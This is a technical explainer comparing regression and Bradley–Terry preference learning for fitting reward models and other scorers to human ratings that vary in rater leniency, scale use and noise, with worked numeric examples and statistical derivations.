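# Preference learning versus regression for fitting a scorer to inconsistent human ratings

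## Scorers, human ratings and the two ways of fitting one to the other

A scorer is a model that rates the quality of an item, such as a chatbot's answer or a pupil's essay, with a single number. Nobody has a formula for the quality of an essay, so developers fit scorers to human judgments, in one of two main ways. In regression, people rate each item, for example 4 out of 5, and the developer trains the scorer to predict the ratings. In preference learning, people judge which of two items is better, and the developer trains the scorer to give that item the higher number. The choice matters beyond cost and convenience mainly because people use the rating scale differently. Some are generous and others strict, and a scorer trained on their raw ratings can learn their generosity along with the quality of the items.

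The choice matters most for reward models, which are scorers that developers use to train another model or select its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard arrangement. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with high numbers. If the reward model wrongly gives high numbers to some kinds of response, the language model learns to produce those too.

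Reward models resemble several older kinds of scorer. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) groups them with the metrics that researchers use to evaluate generated text. Testing bodies mark essays by machine, and speech engineers train scorers to predict the mean opinion score, the average rating that listeners give a recording. In education, the level of a score can matter as much as the ranking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models as essay markers, argues that when a score decides placement or a pass, the individual rater's habits determine whether learners are treated fairly, and agreement on the ranking is not enough to establish fairness.

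### What a rating contains

Suppose two raters, Anna and Ben, score the same two chatbot answers out of 5. Anna gives the first answer a 5 and the second a 4. Ben gives them a 3 and a 2. They agree about which answer is better, and even about how much better, yet they are two points apart on everything. A simple equation describes the situation:

y = s(x) + b + e

Here x is the item, y is the rating it receives, and s(x) is the item's quality, which the scorer should learn. The term b is the rater's leniency, a constant tendency to score high, and is negative for a severe rater. The term e is noise, which varies from one judgment to the next and averages to zero. In the example, the two answers could have qualities of 4 and 3, with b = +1 for Anna, b = −1 for Ben and no noise.

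Those values are partly a convention, because adding one point to both qualities and subtracting one point from both leniencies gives the same four ratings. From the ratings alone, we can tell that Anna is two points more lenient than Ben, but not whether Anna is generous or Ben is harsh, so we usually set the leniencies to average zero.

Leniency can also vary between batches, meaning sets of judgments each gathered by one team, in one period or under one set of instructions. *Bias-Aware Loss for Training Image and Speech Quality Prediction Models* (Mittag, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same file may get substantially different ratings in two listening or viewing experiments, for example because the other files in one experiment were better. A rater can also be a model. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language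 model was the most lenient source of scores and another machine-learning model was the strictest, with the human raters in between.

*Rater effects*, a guest editorial from the educational testing literature, describes leniency and its opposite, severity, as "generally considered the most pervasive and detrimental effect". Raters also differ in other ways, and a remedy for one kind of difference may have no effect on another.

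Scale use is how much of the rating scale a rater uses, apart from leniency. Some raters cluster their scores around the midpoint and others favor the extremes. If a third rater, Clara, gave the two answers a 5 and a 1, she would agree with Anna and Ben about the order, but her scores would differ by four points where theirs differ by one. In the equation, scale use multiplies s(x), while leniency is added to it. A rater's scale use can also vary. Speech researchers use the term "rubber ruler" for listeners' tendency to stretch their scores over the whole scale whatever the absolute quality of the recordings. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) cites an experiment in which scores changed with the share of good samples in the test, even though the reference recordings meant to anchor the scale stayed the same. *Your 2 is My 1, Your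 3 is My 9* (2018) takes its title from the worst case, in which each rater distorts the scale in an arbitrary way that nobody else knows.

Noise can make the same rater give the same item a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday. Raters can also have real disagreements. If Ben values brevity and Anna values thoroughness, they will rank some answers in opposite orders even when each is perfectly consistent. In the equation, s then differs from rater to rater, and no single s(x) is right for both. Asking the same rater again helps to tell noise from disagreement, because a settled taste stays the same while noise varies. Agreement between raters is less useful for separating the two. The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a figure that reflects both slips of attention and differences of opinion in unknown proportions.

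In real data, differences in leniency and scale use usually occur together. *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that male listeners in its data gave higher speech-quality scores than female listeners, with the widest gap for poor recordings and a smaller one as quality rose. A single constant b cannot describe this gap because it changes with quality.

With enough ratings from Anna, the noise averages out, but her leniency remains.

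### Two loss functions

To fit a scorer, a developer picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the scorer's outputs match the judgments, and adjusts the scorer to make it small. Write f(x) for the scorer's output, to keep it apart from the true quality s(x). Regression uses the squared error:

loss = (f(x) − y)²

Anna rates the first answer 5 and Ben rates it 3. If the scorer gives it 3.5, the errors are 1.5 and 0.5, and their squares, 2.25 and 0.25, average 1.25. This average is lowest, at 1, when the scorer gives 4, the mean of the two ratings. So when both raters rate every answer, regression finds the right qualities because the raters' leniencies cancel out.

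Rating everything twice is expensive, though, so often each item goes to only one rater. Suppose Ben rates the first answer 3 and Anna rates the second 4. A scorer that reproduces these ratings has zero loss but ranks the worse answer above the better one, and the training metrics don't show the mistake. On a large dataset, a scorer won't simply memorise ratings, but it can make a similar mistake. If lenient raters happened to see more of the long answers, or more of the answers from a newer chatbot, the scorer can learn to credit length or the newer chatbot's style. If items had been assigned to raters at random, leniency would act more like additional noise.

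Preference learning starts from the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of item A beating item B is a logistic function of the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(f(A) − f(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches 1 as the gap grows. The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what the rater in fact chose:

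loss = −log σ(f(winner) − f(loser))

If a scorer gives the two answers 4 and 3, the gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. Anna and Ben both prefer the first answer, so each contributes a loss of 0.31. If the scorer reversed the two scores, it would give their choice a probability of only 0.27, and each would contribute a loss of 1.31.

Now add 100 to every score. The scorer says 104 and 103, the gap is still 1, and the loss is still 0.31. In general

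σ((f(A) + c) − (f(B) + c)) = σ(f(A) − f(B))

for any constant c, because c appears twice and subtracts out. Under squared error the same shift would be a disaster: a score of 104 against Anna's rating of 5 costs 9,801. For reward models the indifference goes further. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the constant may even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any comparison probability, provided that both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

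A scorer fitted this way therefore has no natural zero, and somebody has to choose one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conventions, which are to make all scores sum to zero or to pin one item at zero. InstructGPT's developers shifted their reward model so that answers written by their human raters had an average score of 0. For a closely related reason, a rater's constant leniency cancels when that rater makes the comparison. The lack of a natural zero is a handicap when someone needs to know whether an answer is good, not just better than another.

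By contrast, the fit does determine the size of the gaps, because doubling both scores widens the gap to 2, raises the probability to 0.88 and so changes the loss. The gaps are measured in log-odds rather than rating-scale points, so a 4 from a Bradley–Terry scorer is not comparable to a 4 from a regression scorer. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater prefers the higher-scored item, and if raters chose more erratically, the fitted scores would move closer together.

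### Comparisons asked for and comparisons derived

A developer can ask raters for comparisons or derive them from ratings. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, with each response appearing in several of them. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in one pass through the data, so they switched to training on all the pairs from one prompt together.

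Comparisons can be derived from ratings alone. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), each scientist rated five hypotheses, and the researchers paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist, counting the higher-rated one as the winner. They then trained reward models on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. The best reward model picked the hypothesis the scientist preferred about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each pair must be a within-rater pair, meaning that the same rater judged both items in the same batch. Mixing raters would bring back the differences in leniency. If Anna is more lenient than Ben, for example, her 4 for the worse answer would beat his 3 for the better one.

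Comparisons derived from scores miss some preferences that raters express when they compare answers directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, but raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Derived comparisons can only treat those pairs as ties or leave them out. In early experiments, the team found that derived comparisons made poorer training data for Bradley–Terry models.

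*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports much weaker agreement. For about 60% of the data, the preferences derived from raters' scores conflicted with their rankings. Ties probably explain much of the conflict. Human raters judged the two answers equal in 40.8% of cases when rating and 30.9% when ranking, and when they rated one answer higher, the two methods agreed more often than not.

### Where the methods came from

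In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to place items such as handwriting specimens on a scale of quality using only how often people judged one better than another. Thurstone assumed that the perceived excellence of a specimen varies from one look to the next, and he treated the zero of the scale as arbitrary. He also noticed that leniency affects both specimens in a pair, since a judge in a mood "slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily" would see more merit in each.

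The logistic version appeared almost at the same time, in work on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), which adds that in practice it usually gives results very similar to Thurstone's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the model into deep reinforcement learning. Its raters watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better behaviour, which in some tasks they found easier than giving an absolute score. The InstructGPT paper applied the same loss to a general-purpose language model. According to Lambert's lecture on training with human feedback, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone now trains on pairs and keeps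 ratings as supplementary data.

Wang and colleagues noted that regression reward models were among the strongest on a leading benchmark in 2024. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) find that most published studies favor comparisons, but observe that ratings are far more abundant and still the default in most applications. They propose a model that learns from both.

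There are three approaches to handling inconsistent raters. The first is to fit the scorer with the logistic loss to pairs of items rated by the same person, so that a rater's constant leniency doesn't affect the scorer. The second is to keep using regression on the ratings, which are quick to collect and carry an absolute level, and to control the inconsistency by other means. The third is to estimate quality and leniency together. MBNet, a speech-quality scorer discussed in *LDNet* (2021), does this with one network that predicts the average score and a second that predicts how far a given listener's score departs from that average. Only the first network is used after training.

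## The case for comparisons

The argument for comparisons starts from what regression does with leniency.

### What regression learns

For any item x, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(f(x) − y)² | x] = (f(x) − E[y | x])² + Var(y | x)

E[y | x] is the average rating of items like x, and Var(y | x) is the spread of ratings around that average. The scorer can't change the spread, so it reaches its lowest loss by predicting the average. Since y = s(x) + b + e, and the noise e averages to zero, the scorer ends up with

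f(x) = s(x) + E[b | x]

In words, it learns the quality plus the average leniency of the people who rated items like x.

When raters are assigned to items at random, that average leniency is the same for every kind of item, so it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. Leniency still raises the variance of the ratings from Var(e) to Var(e) + Var(b), but a developer can overcome this noise by collecting more ratings. If lenient raters are given a particular kind of item, however, E[b | x] differs between kinds of item, and the scorer learns the difference as if it were quality. Collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't help, because it only estimates s(x) + E[b | x] more precisely.

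A scorer can absorb leniency only if it correlates with something detectable in the items. A formula that uses only essay length could absorb only the leniency that correlates with length. A large neural network can detect much more. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained a language model to predict which crowdworker had written each example in three datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of commonsense questions, it identified the five most productive writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, a far larger dataset with 380 writers, the scores stayed below 0.5. Telling the model who wrote each example also improved its answers, for instance from 52.2% to 56.4% correct on a set of science questions, so a network could improve its predictions by inferring who the writer is.

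These crowdworkers wrote the text, however, while people who rate chatbot answers usually only read it, so their personal style doesn't appear in it. A scorer can learn a rater's leniency only if something else links the items to the rater, such as a batch that contains only one chatbot's answers.

Raters' generosity can be linked to the topics they rate. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose and rated the answers with a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did. If older people were also more generous with the slider, regression on the raw scores would score answers about travel too highly. This bias would be limited, because people from different backgrounds also shared many subjects. In 84% of the small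 clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as demographically mixed as expected by chance.

The tie between rater and item is much tighter in the study of AI-generated hypotheses described earlier, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each scientist rated hypotheses derived from their own paper. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, although they judged the quality no differently, and medical scientists were about 8% more favorable than social scientists. A scorer can easily recognize a medical hypothesis from its vocabulary, so if it were trained by regression on willingness to adopt, it would learn to score medical hypotheses higher.

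AI-generated ideas in social science may deserve their lower ratings. They also received lower ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, and Bao and colleagues think the social scientists' skepticism is justified. But when every scientist rates a different set of hypotheses, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the raters are harsh or the ideas are weak. Within-rater pairs avoid this problem by comparing only hypotheses from the same paper, but they discard the whole difference between the fields, including any part that reflects quality.

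Mittag and colleagues measured how much differences between batches can harm a scorer. They added noise to 320 speech recordings, calculated a quality score for each from the amount of noise, and divided the recordings into four batches. They then distorted the scores in three batches, using a linear function for two and a curved one for the third. A network trained with plain squared error on the undistorted scores reached a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of new recordings. With the distorted scores, the correlation fell to 0.77. All the recordings had noise from the same narrow range, so most of the drop probably came from the differences in scale rather than from one batch having better recordings. Dividing good and bad recordings unevenly among the batches could have lowered the correlation further.

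The distortions in that experiment were deliberately extreme. On eleven real speech and image datasets, a loss that corrects for differences between batches improved the correlation by at most 0.05, and on one dataset it did slightly worse than plain squared error. These results suggest that differences in leniency between batches often do only modest harm, though the gains would understate the harm if the correction is imperfect.

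### Three items and two raters

Regression can get the ranking exactly backwards, even when the ratings contain no random noise. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have true qualities of 2, 3 and 4. A strict rater, who scores everything one point too low, judges B and C. A lenient rater, who scores everything two points too high, judges A and B.

| Answer | True quality | Strict rater (−1) | Lenient rater (+2) | Average rating |
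|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | not rated | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | not rated | 3 |

Each answer's average rating is its true quality plus the average leniency of its raters, so A averages 2 + 2 = 4, B averages 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and C averages 4 − 1 = 3. A scorer that fits these averages ranks A first and C last, which reverses the true order. The averages would be the same if a thousand equally strict raters and a thousand equally lenient ones repeated the exercise.

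Subtracting each rater's own average before the regression would restore the right order here, but it would also shrink the gap between A and C from two points to one. The strict rater happened to get the better answers, so that rater's average reflects both severity and answer quality, and subtracting it removes some of the real difference in quality. Mittag and colleagues warn that when two batches cover different ranges of quality, normalising the ratings can even increase the bias.

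The strict rater scored C above B, and the lenient rater scored B above A. Both within-rater comparisons are correct, and together they give the true order of C, B, A. Nobody rated both A and C, so the order of those two depends on B, which both raters judged.

The result depends on comparing only ratings from the same rater. Suppose the developer also pairs the lenient rater's 4 for A with the strict rater's 3 for C. A now beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. No set of scores can agree with all three results, and the Bradley–Terry model fits them best by giving all three answers the same score, so adding this one false pair erases the ranking.

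If the developer ignores who gave each rating and pairs every rating with every rating of a different answer, this adds two more false results, A beating B and B beating C. A and B have then each beaten the other once, as have B and C, while A has beaten C. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for A, 0 for B and −0.53 for C, which is the same wrong order as with regression.

### Why leniency cancels

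Write y_A and y_B for one rater's ratings of two items. Their difference is

y_A − y_B = (s(A) + b + e_A) − (s(B) + b + e_B) = s(A) − s(B) + e_A − e_B

The leniency b appears once with each sign, so it cancels. This holds for any value of b and any set of items the rater received, so the developer does not need to assign items at random or estimate b.

If two different raters supply the ratings, the difference contains an extra term, b₁ − b₂. With uneven assignment this term can point consistently in the wrong direction, as it did for A and C. With random assignment it averages to zero but still adds noise. When the individual errors are independent, the variances of the two gaps are

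one rater: 2 Var(e)

two raters: 2 Var(e) + 2 Var(b)

If leniency varies between raters as much as noise varies between judgments, the difference between two items' scores has twice the variance when the scores come from two raters instead of one. The developer would then need twice as many pairs to estimate the difference in quality equally well. If raters are about equally lenient, having the same rater score both items gains almost nothing.

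Raters can differ widely in how lenient they are and how often they give extreme scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, the raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

Subtraction can't remove a difference in scale use, but a weaker piece of information survives it. Suppose a rater turns an impression of quality into a rating by some rule h, and h is increasing, meaning that a better impression always gets a higher rating. Then

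h(u) > h(v) exactly when u > v

The rule may stretch the top of the scale, compress the bottom, or both. It changes the size of the difference between two ratings but never its sign. Random error in the rater's impression can still reverse a judgment, but the rule adds no reversals of its own.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* makes this assumption. In one of its examples, a moderate reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to an extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9. The gap grows from 0.1 to 0.8, but both reviewers rank the same item first. The paper quotes an older argument for using rankings when people use "completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences", but disputes the common belief that only the ranking in such ratings is useful.

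Real rating scales have only a few steps, so a rater may give two items the same score despite seeing a difference. A coarse scale can hide the order of two items this way, but it can't reverse it. For example, if a rater gives a 1 or a 5 to 81% of items, about a third or more of randomly chosen pairs will be ties, even if the rater uses those two scores equally often.

### Pairing, signs and the logistic loss

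Training on comparisons usually combines pairing ratings from the same rater, keeping only the sign of each pair's difference, and using the logistic loss. These steps solve different problems, and a developer could adopt any of them separately, although people often discuss them as one method.

Pairing within a rater removes leniency. It doesn't require anyone to throw away the size of the difference, since a developer can fit the gaps between ratings by squared error:

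loss = ((f(A) − f(B)) − (y_A − y_B))²

Anna and Ben each scored the first answer one point above the second, while a third rater, Clara, scored it four points above. The best-fitting gap is the average of the three, 2 points. Anna's generosity and Ben's severity don't affect it, but Clara's wide use of the scale doubles it from 1 to 2.

Keeping only the sign also removes differences in scale use. Anna, Ben and Clara's ratings now all show only that the first answer is better. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, took this approach. Its 19,578 published comparisons include scores for the strength of each preference, but it used only the sign to train the reward model. It treated a tie as a 50% chance for either answer, which pushes the scorer to give the two answers similar scores.

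Comparisons discard the size of the gap between two ratings, and some developers prefer to keep part of that information. Bao and colleagues trained on within-scientist pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss but added a margin proportional to the difference between the two ratings. The margin pushes the scorer to separate two hypotheses more widely when the scientist rated them further apart. It also reintroduces some of the differences in how scientists use the scale, because a pair from someone like Clara would carry four times the margin of a pair from someone like Anna.

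The logistic loss limits how hard any one pair can pull on the scorer. Let g be the scorer's gap in favor of the item that the rater chose. The slope of the loss with respect to g is

−(1 − σ(g))

and its size never exceeds 1. Suppose the scorer puts the first answer ahead by 1, and a careless rater enters the scores the wrong way round, giving it a 1 and the second answer a 5. Squared error on the gap pulls the scorer towards this mistake with a force of 2 × (1 + 4) = 10. The logistic loss pulls with a force of 0.73. A pair that favors the first answer pulls the other way with a force of 0.27, so about three correct pairs are enough to balance the mistake.

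That protects a scorer against occasional wild judgments, but not against mistakes that many raters share. Even when the scorer is very confident, a pair that contradicts it still produces a gradient of magnitude close to 1 with respect to the score difference, and the gradients from many such pairs add up. The logistic loss also doesn't remove leniency. The false comparison between A and C still harmed the fit, even though it went through the same loss as the true ones.

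### The same trick in statistics

Statisticians have long used comparisons to remove constants they don't care about. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test results in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. He wanted comparisons between questions that didn't depend on who took the test. Developers of scorers similarly want comparisons between items that don't depend on who rated them.

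The connection is exact when a rater simply approves or disapproves of each item. Suppose the chance of approval is σ(s(x) + b), so that a lenient rater approves more of everything. Take two items and assume that the rater judges them independently. The chance of approving only A is

e^(s(A) + b) / [(1 + e^(s(A) + b)) (1 + e^(s(B) + b))]

and the chance of approving only B has the same denominator, with e^(s(B) + b) on top. If we know that the rater approved exactly one of the two, the chance that it was A is therefore

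e^(s(A) + b) / (e^(s(A) + b) + e^(s(B) + b)) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

The rater's leniency cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. Statisticians call this a conditional likelihood because it takes the number of approvals as given and models only which item received them. Cases where a rater approved both items or neither drop out, because they reflect the rater's leniency and don't show which item is better. With five-point ratings and ordinary noise, the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation.

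Epidemiologists use the same idea in conditional logistic regression, which Norman Breslow, Nicholas Day and colleagues developed in 1978. To study whether exercise prevents heart disease, for example, researchers can match each patient with a healthy person of the same age from the same neighborhood. Anything that raises the risk equally for both people cancels out, just as a rater's leniency does.

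Estimating the constants instead can produce large errors. If every pair has its own constant, each new pair adds another unknown, so the number of unknowns grows as fast as the data. Ordinary logistic regression on matched pairs then converges to the square of the correct odds ratio. If the true odds in favor of A were 3 to 1, the estimate would be 9 to 1, however many pairs the researchers collected.

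This warning applies when each rater gives very few yes-or-no judgments. Regression with squared error and a constant for each rater can still estimate the gaps in quality without this bias. The conditional approach has the advantage of not estimating leniency at all, but it isn't the only way to deal with it.

### Weighting the pairs

A rater who scores n items supplies n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five ratings give 10 pairs, and fifty give 1,225. If a hundred people rate five items each and one person rates fifty, that person supplies 9% of the ratings but 55% of the pairs. Unless the developer reduces the weight of those pairs, the scorer will mostly learn one person's opinions.

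The extra pairs don't add a matching amount of information. Fifty ratings give 1,225 pairs but only 49 independent gaps, because if we know how far A is ahead of B and how far B is ahead of C, we also know how far A is ahead of C. An error in one rating also affects all 49 pairs that include it.

For squared error, algebra supplies the right weight. Write r for the error that the scorer makes on each of one rater's items, y − f(x), and r̄ for the average of those errors. Then

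sum over all pairs of (r_i − r_j)² = n × sum over all items of (r_i − r̄)²

If a rater gives n ratings and each pair of them has a weight of 1/n, the pairwise squared loss equals an ordinary regression loss after removing the rater's average error. The rater's influence then grows roughly in proportion to n rather than n². This equality doesn't hold for the logistic loss, but 1/n is a reasonable starting weight there too.

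Reward-model developers often reduce the weight further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which each pair from a prompt with K answers is weighted by one over the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, so that every prompt counts equally. This makes little difference when K ranges from 4 to 9, as it did for InstructGPT. But weighting raters the same way would give someone with fifty ratings no more influence than someone with two, and so waste much of the information in the fifty ratings.

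InstructGPT's developers also kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, each training step used 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, drawn from at most 576 different answers.

Another option is to leave out pairs whose result follows from the others. In their test set, Bao and colleagues kept the first hypothesis against the second and the second against the third, but dropped the first against the third. A developer can also keep all the pairs and treat them as independent. Fang and colleagues note that this still gives a recognised kind of estimator, although the model is strictly wrong. The main danger is that counting 1,225 pairs as independent judgments will make the scores look more certain than they are.

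### Scores that grow without limit

Perfectly consistent comparisons create a different problem, because they put no limit on the gaps between scores. In the example with three answers, C beat B, B beat A, and no result contradicted either, so widening the gaps always lowers the logistic loss. Regression doesn't have this problem, because a rating of 4 gives the scorer a definite target.

Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that Bradley–Terry scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. An answer that wins all its comparisons breaks this condition. In a large tournament where every player has many matches, upsets usually satisfy it. Comparisons of chatbot answers are much sparser, and many answers appear in only a few pairs.

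The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme scores. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared scores, the fit gives C, B and A scores of about 1.18, 0 and −1.18. Reducing the multiplier to 0.01 changes the scores to about 2.82, 0 and −2.82, which keeps the order but more than doubles the gaps. When the data are this consistent, the size of a gap depends heavily on the developer's choice of penalty, so it is weak evidence of how much better one answer is than another.

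A neural scorer gives similar texts similar scores, which limits it somewhat, but it can still push the two scores in a training pair too far apart. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry reward models whose predicted probabilities converge to 1, and proposes a penalty that keeps the best solution away from that extreme. Stopping training early also helps. InstructGPT's developers trained their reward model for one pass through the data, after finding that several passes quickly made it worse at predicting new comparisons.

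### Leniency that changes

A rater's leniency cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same for both items. Suppose Ben starts the day strict, with a leniency of −1, and ends it generous, at +1. In the morning he gives a 3 to an answer whose quality is 4. In the afternoon he gives a 4 to an answer whose quality is 3. Comparing his two ratings ranks the worse answer higher, because his leniency changed by 2 points and the answers differ in quality by only 1.

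Listening tests show one way this can happen. Mittag and colleagues describe how people tend to rate a mediocre recording higher just after hearing one or two poor ones, and lower just after hearing good ones. Researchers usually randomize the order for each listener, which turns the effect into noise. But if Ben had judged all of an older chatbot's answers in the morning and all of a newer one's in the afternoon, his drift would favor the newer chatbot in every pair comparing the two, and more ratings on the same schedule wouldn't correct it.

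Working conditions could have similar effects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a rater's state during the work may systematically distort preference data, and that the distortion may carry through to the reward model. The paper presents this as a possibility to audit for and does not measure the effect.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in the PRISM data in which the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt on different occasions and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. Because the search covered only differences of at least 15 points, it doesn't show how common such changes are. It also doesn't show whether they came from drift or carelessness. Either way, if one of those scores were compared with the same person's score for another answer, which answer came out ahead could depend on the occasion.

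The simplest precaution is to pair items that the rater judged close together in time, or to show both at once. Showing both at once brings a possible bias of its own, because a rater may favor whichever answer comes first. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of comparisons that raters awarded to option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. Part of that spread may be a habit of choosing A. Such a habit works like home advantage in sport and adds a constant to the gap:

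P(A beats B) = σ(f(A) − f(B) + h)

h applies to only one side, so it doesn't cancel as leniency does. Developers can make it harmless on average by randomising which answer comes first.

*BA-DPO* (2026) works out when a rater's taste for a certain attribute affects their comparisons. The taste cancels when both answers have the attribute or both lack it, but remains in full when only one has it. If Anna likes bullet points, for example, her taste doesn't affect her comparison of two answers that both use them, but it gives an answer with bullet points a constant advantage over one without.

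## The case for ratings

Converting ratings to comparisons removes a rater's leniency, but it also discards the level of each answer and the size of the gap between them. Suppose Anna gives two bad answers a 2 and a 1, and two good answers a 5 and a 4. In both pairs the comparison records only that the first answer is better, so a scorer trained on comparisons alone can't learn from them which pair was good. If Anna gives a third pair a 5 and a 1, the comparison is the same again, although the gap is four times as wide.

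### Who needs level and size

Removing leniency from Anna's ratings also removes information about the overall level of the answers, because her ratings rise in the same way whether all the answers improve or she becomes more generous. One person's ratings are therefore a poor guide to level, but averaging across raters helps if they receive items at random. If leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of one point, it typically shifts the average of 25 raters by about 0.2 points.

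Decisions other than school placement also depend on level. A developer whose chatbot drafts five answers and shows the best one may prefer to show none if all five are bad. A Bradley–Terry scorer can pick the best draft, but somebody still has to rate some answers to set the pass mark.

The absolute level of the scores matters less for training a chatbot, because adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one prompt doesn't change which answer the training favors. The size of the differences between scores does matter, because training often improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*) trained a language model on comparisons in a standard way and tracked its loss on 100 held-out examples. The overall loss fell, but it rose on 27% of the examples.

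Counting wins between two models can favor the worse one, because it ignores the size of each difference. For example, suppose two models are compared on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, and Model B is better by 0.2 units on each of the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better by 99.6 units in total.

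Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always choose the best model if it receives only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. For example, suppose one model answers the first of two prompts better and another model answers the second better. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, but they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so however many the algorithm receives, it chooses the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

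The Bradley–Terry model estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often people prefer it. But that frequency measures how reliably people notice a difference, which isn't the same as how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they would prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

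To measure the size of preferences directly, five raters stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, giving over 25,000 such judgments. They said that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could also say which model they preferred as a whole. Training on the amounts favored the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons.

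These results support collecting the sizes of differences between answers, but they support ordinary ratings less strongly. Each amount compares two answers that one rater saw together, so it doesn't show how good either answer is on its own, and the rater's constant leniency cancels out. Whitfill and Slocum also criticize ordinary five-point scales because a 5 isn't necessarily worth five times as much as a 1. Raters differ in how freely they spend imaginary money, so the researchers recommend dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation.

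### How much information the sign keeps

Statisticians can calculate how much information a comparison loses by keeping only the sign of a difference. Let d be the true gap in quality between two items, and suppose that one rater's ratings of them differ by d plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ. The better item then gets the higher rating with probability Φ(z), where z = d/τ is the gap in units of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

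Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Halving the information in each judgment means that a developer needs twice as many judgments for the same precision. The full difference contains 1/τ² of information about d. For an outcome with only two possible values, the information is the squared slope of its probability, divided by the probability times its complement. Dividing this by 1/τ² gives the share of the information that the sign keeps:

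φ(z)² / [Φ(z) (1 − Φ(z))]

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. When the gap is close to zero, φ(z)² is about 1/(2π) and the denominator is about 1/4, so the share is about 2/π, or 64%. This is the most the sign can keep, and the share falls quickly as the gap grows.

| Gap, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance that the better item gets the higher rating | Information kept by the sign | Comparisons needed to match one numeric difference |
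|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

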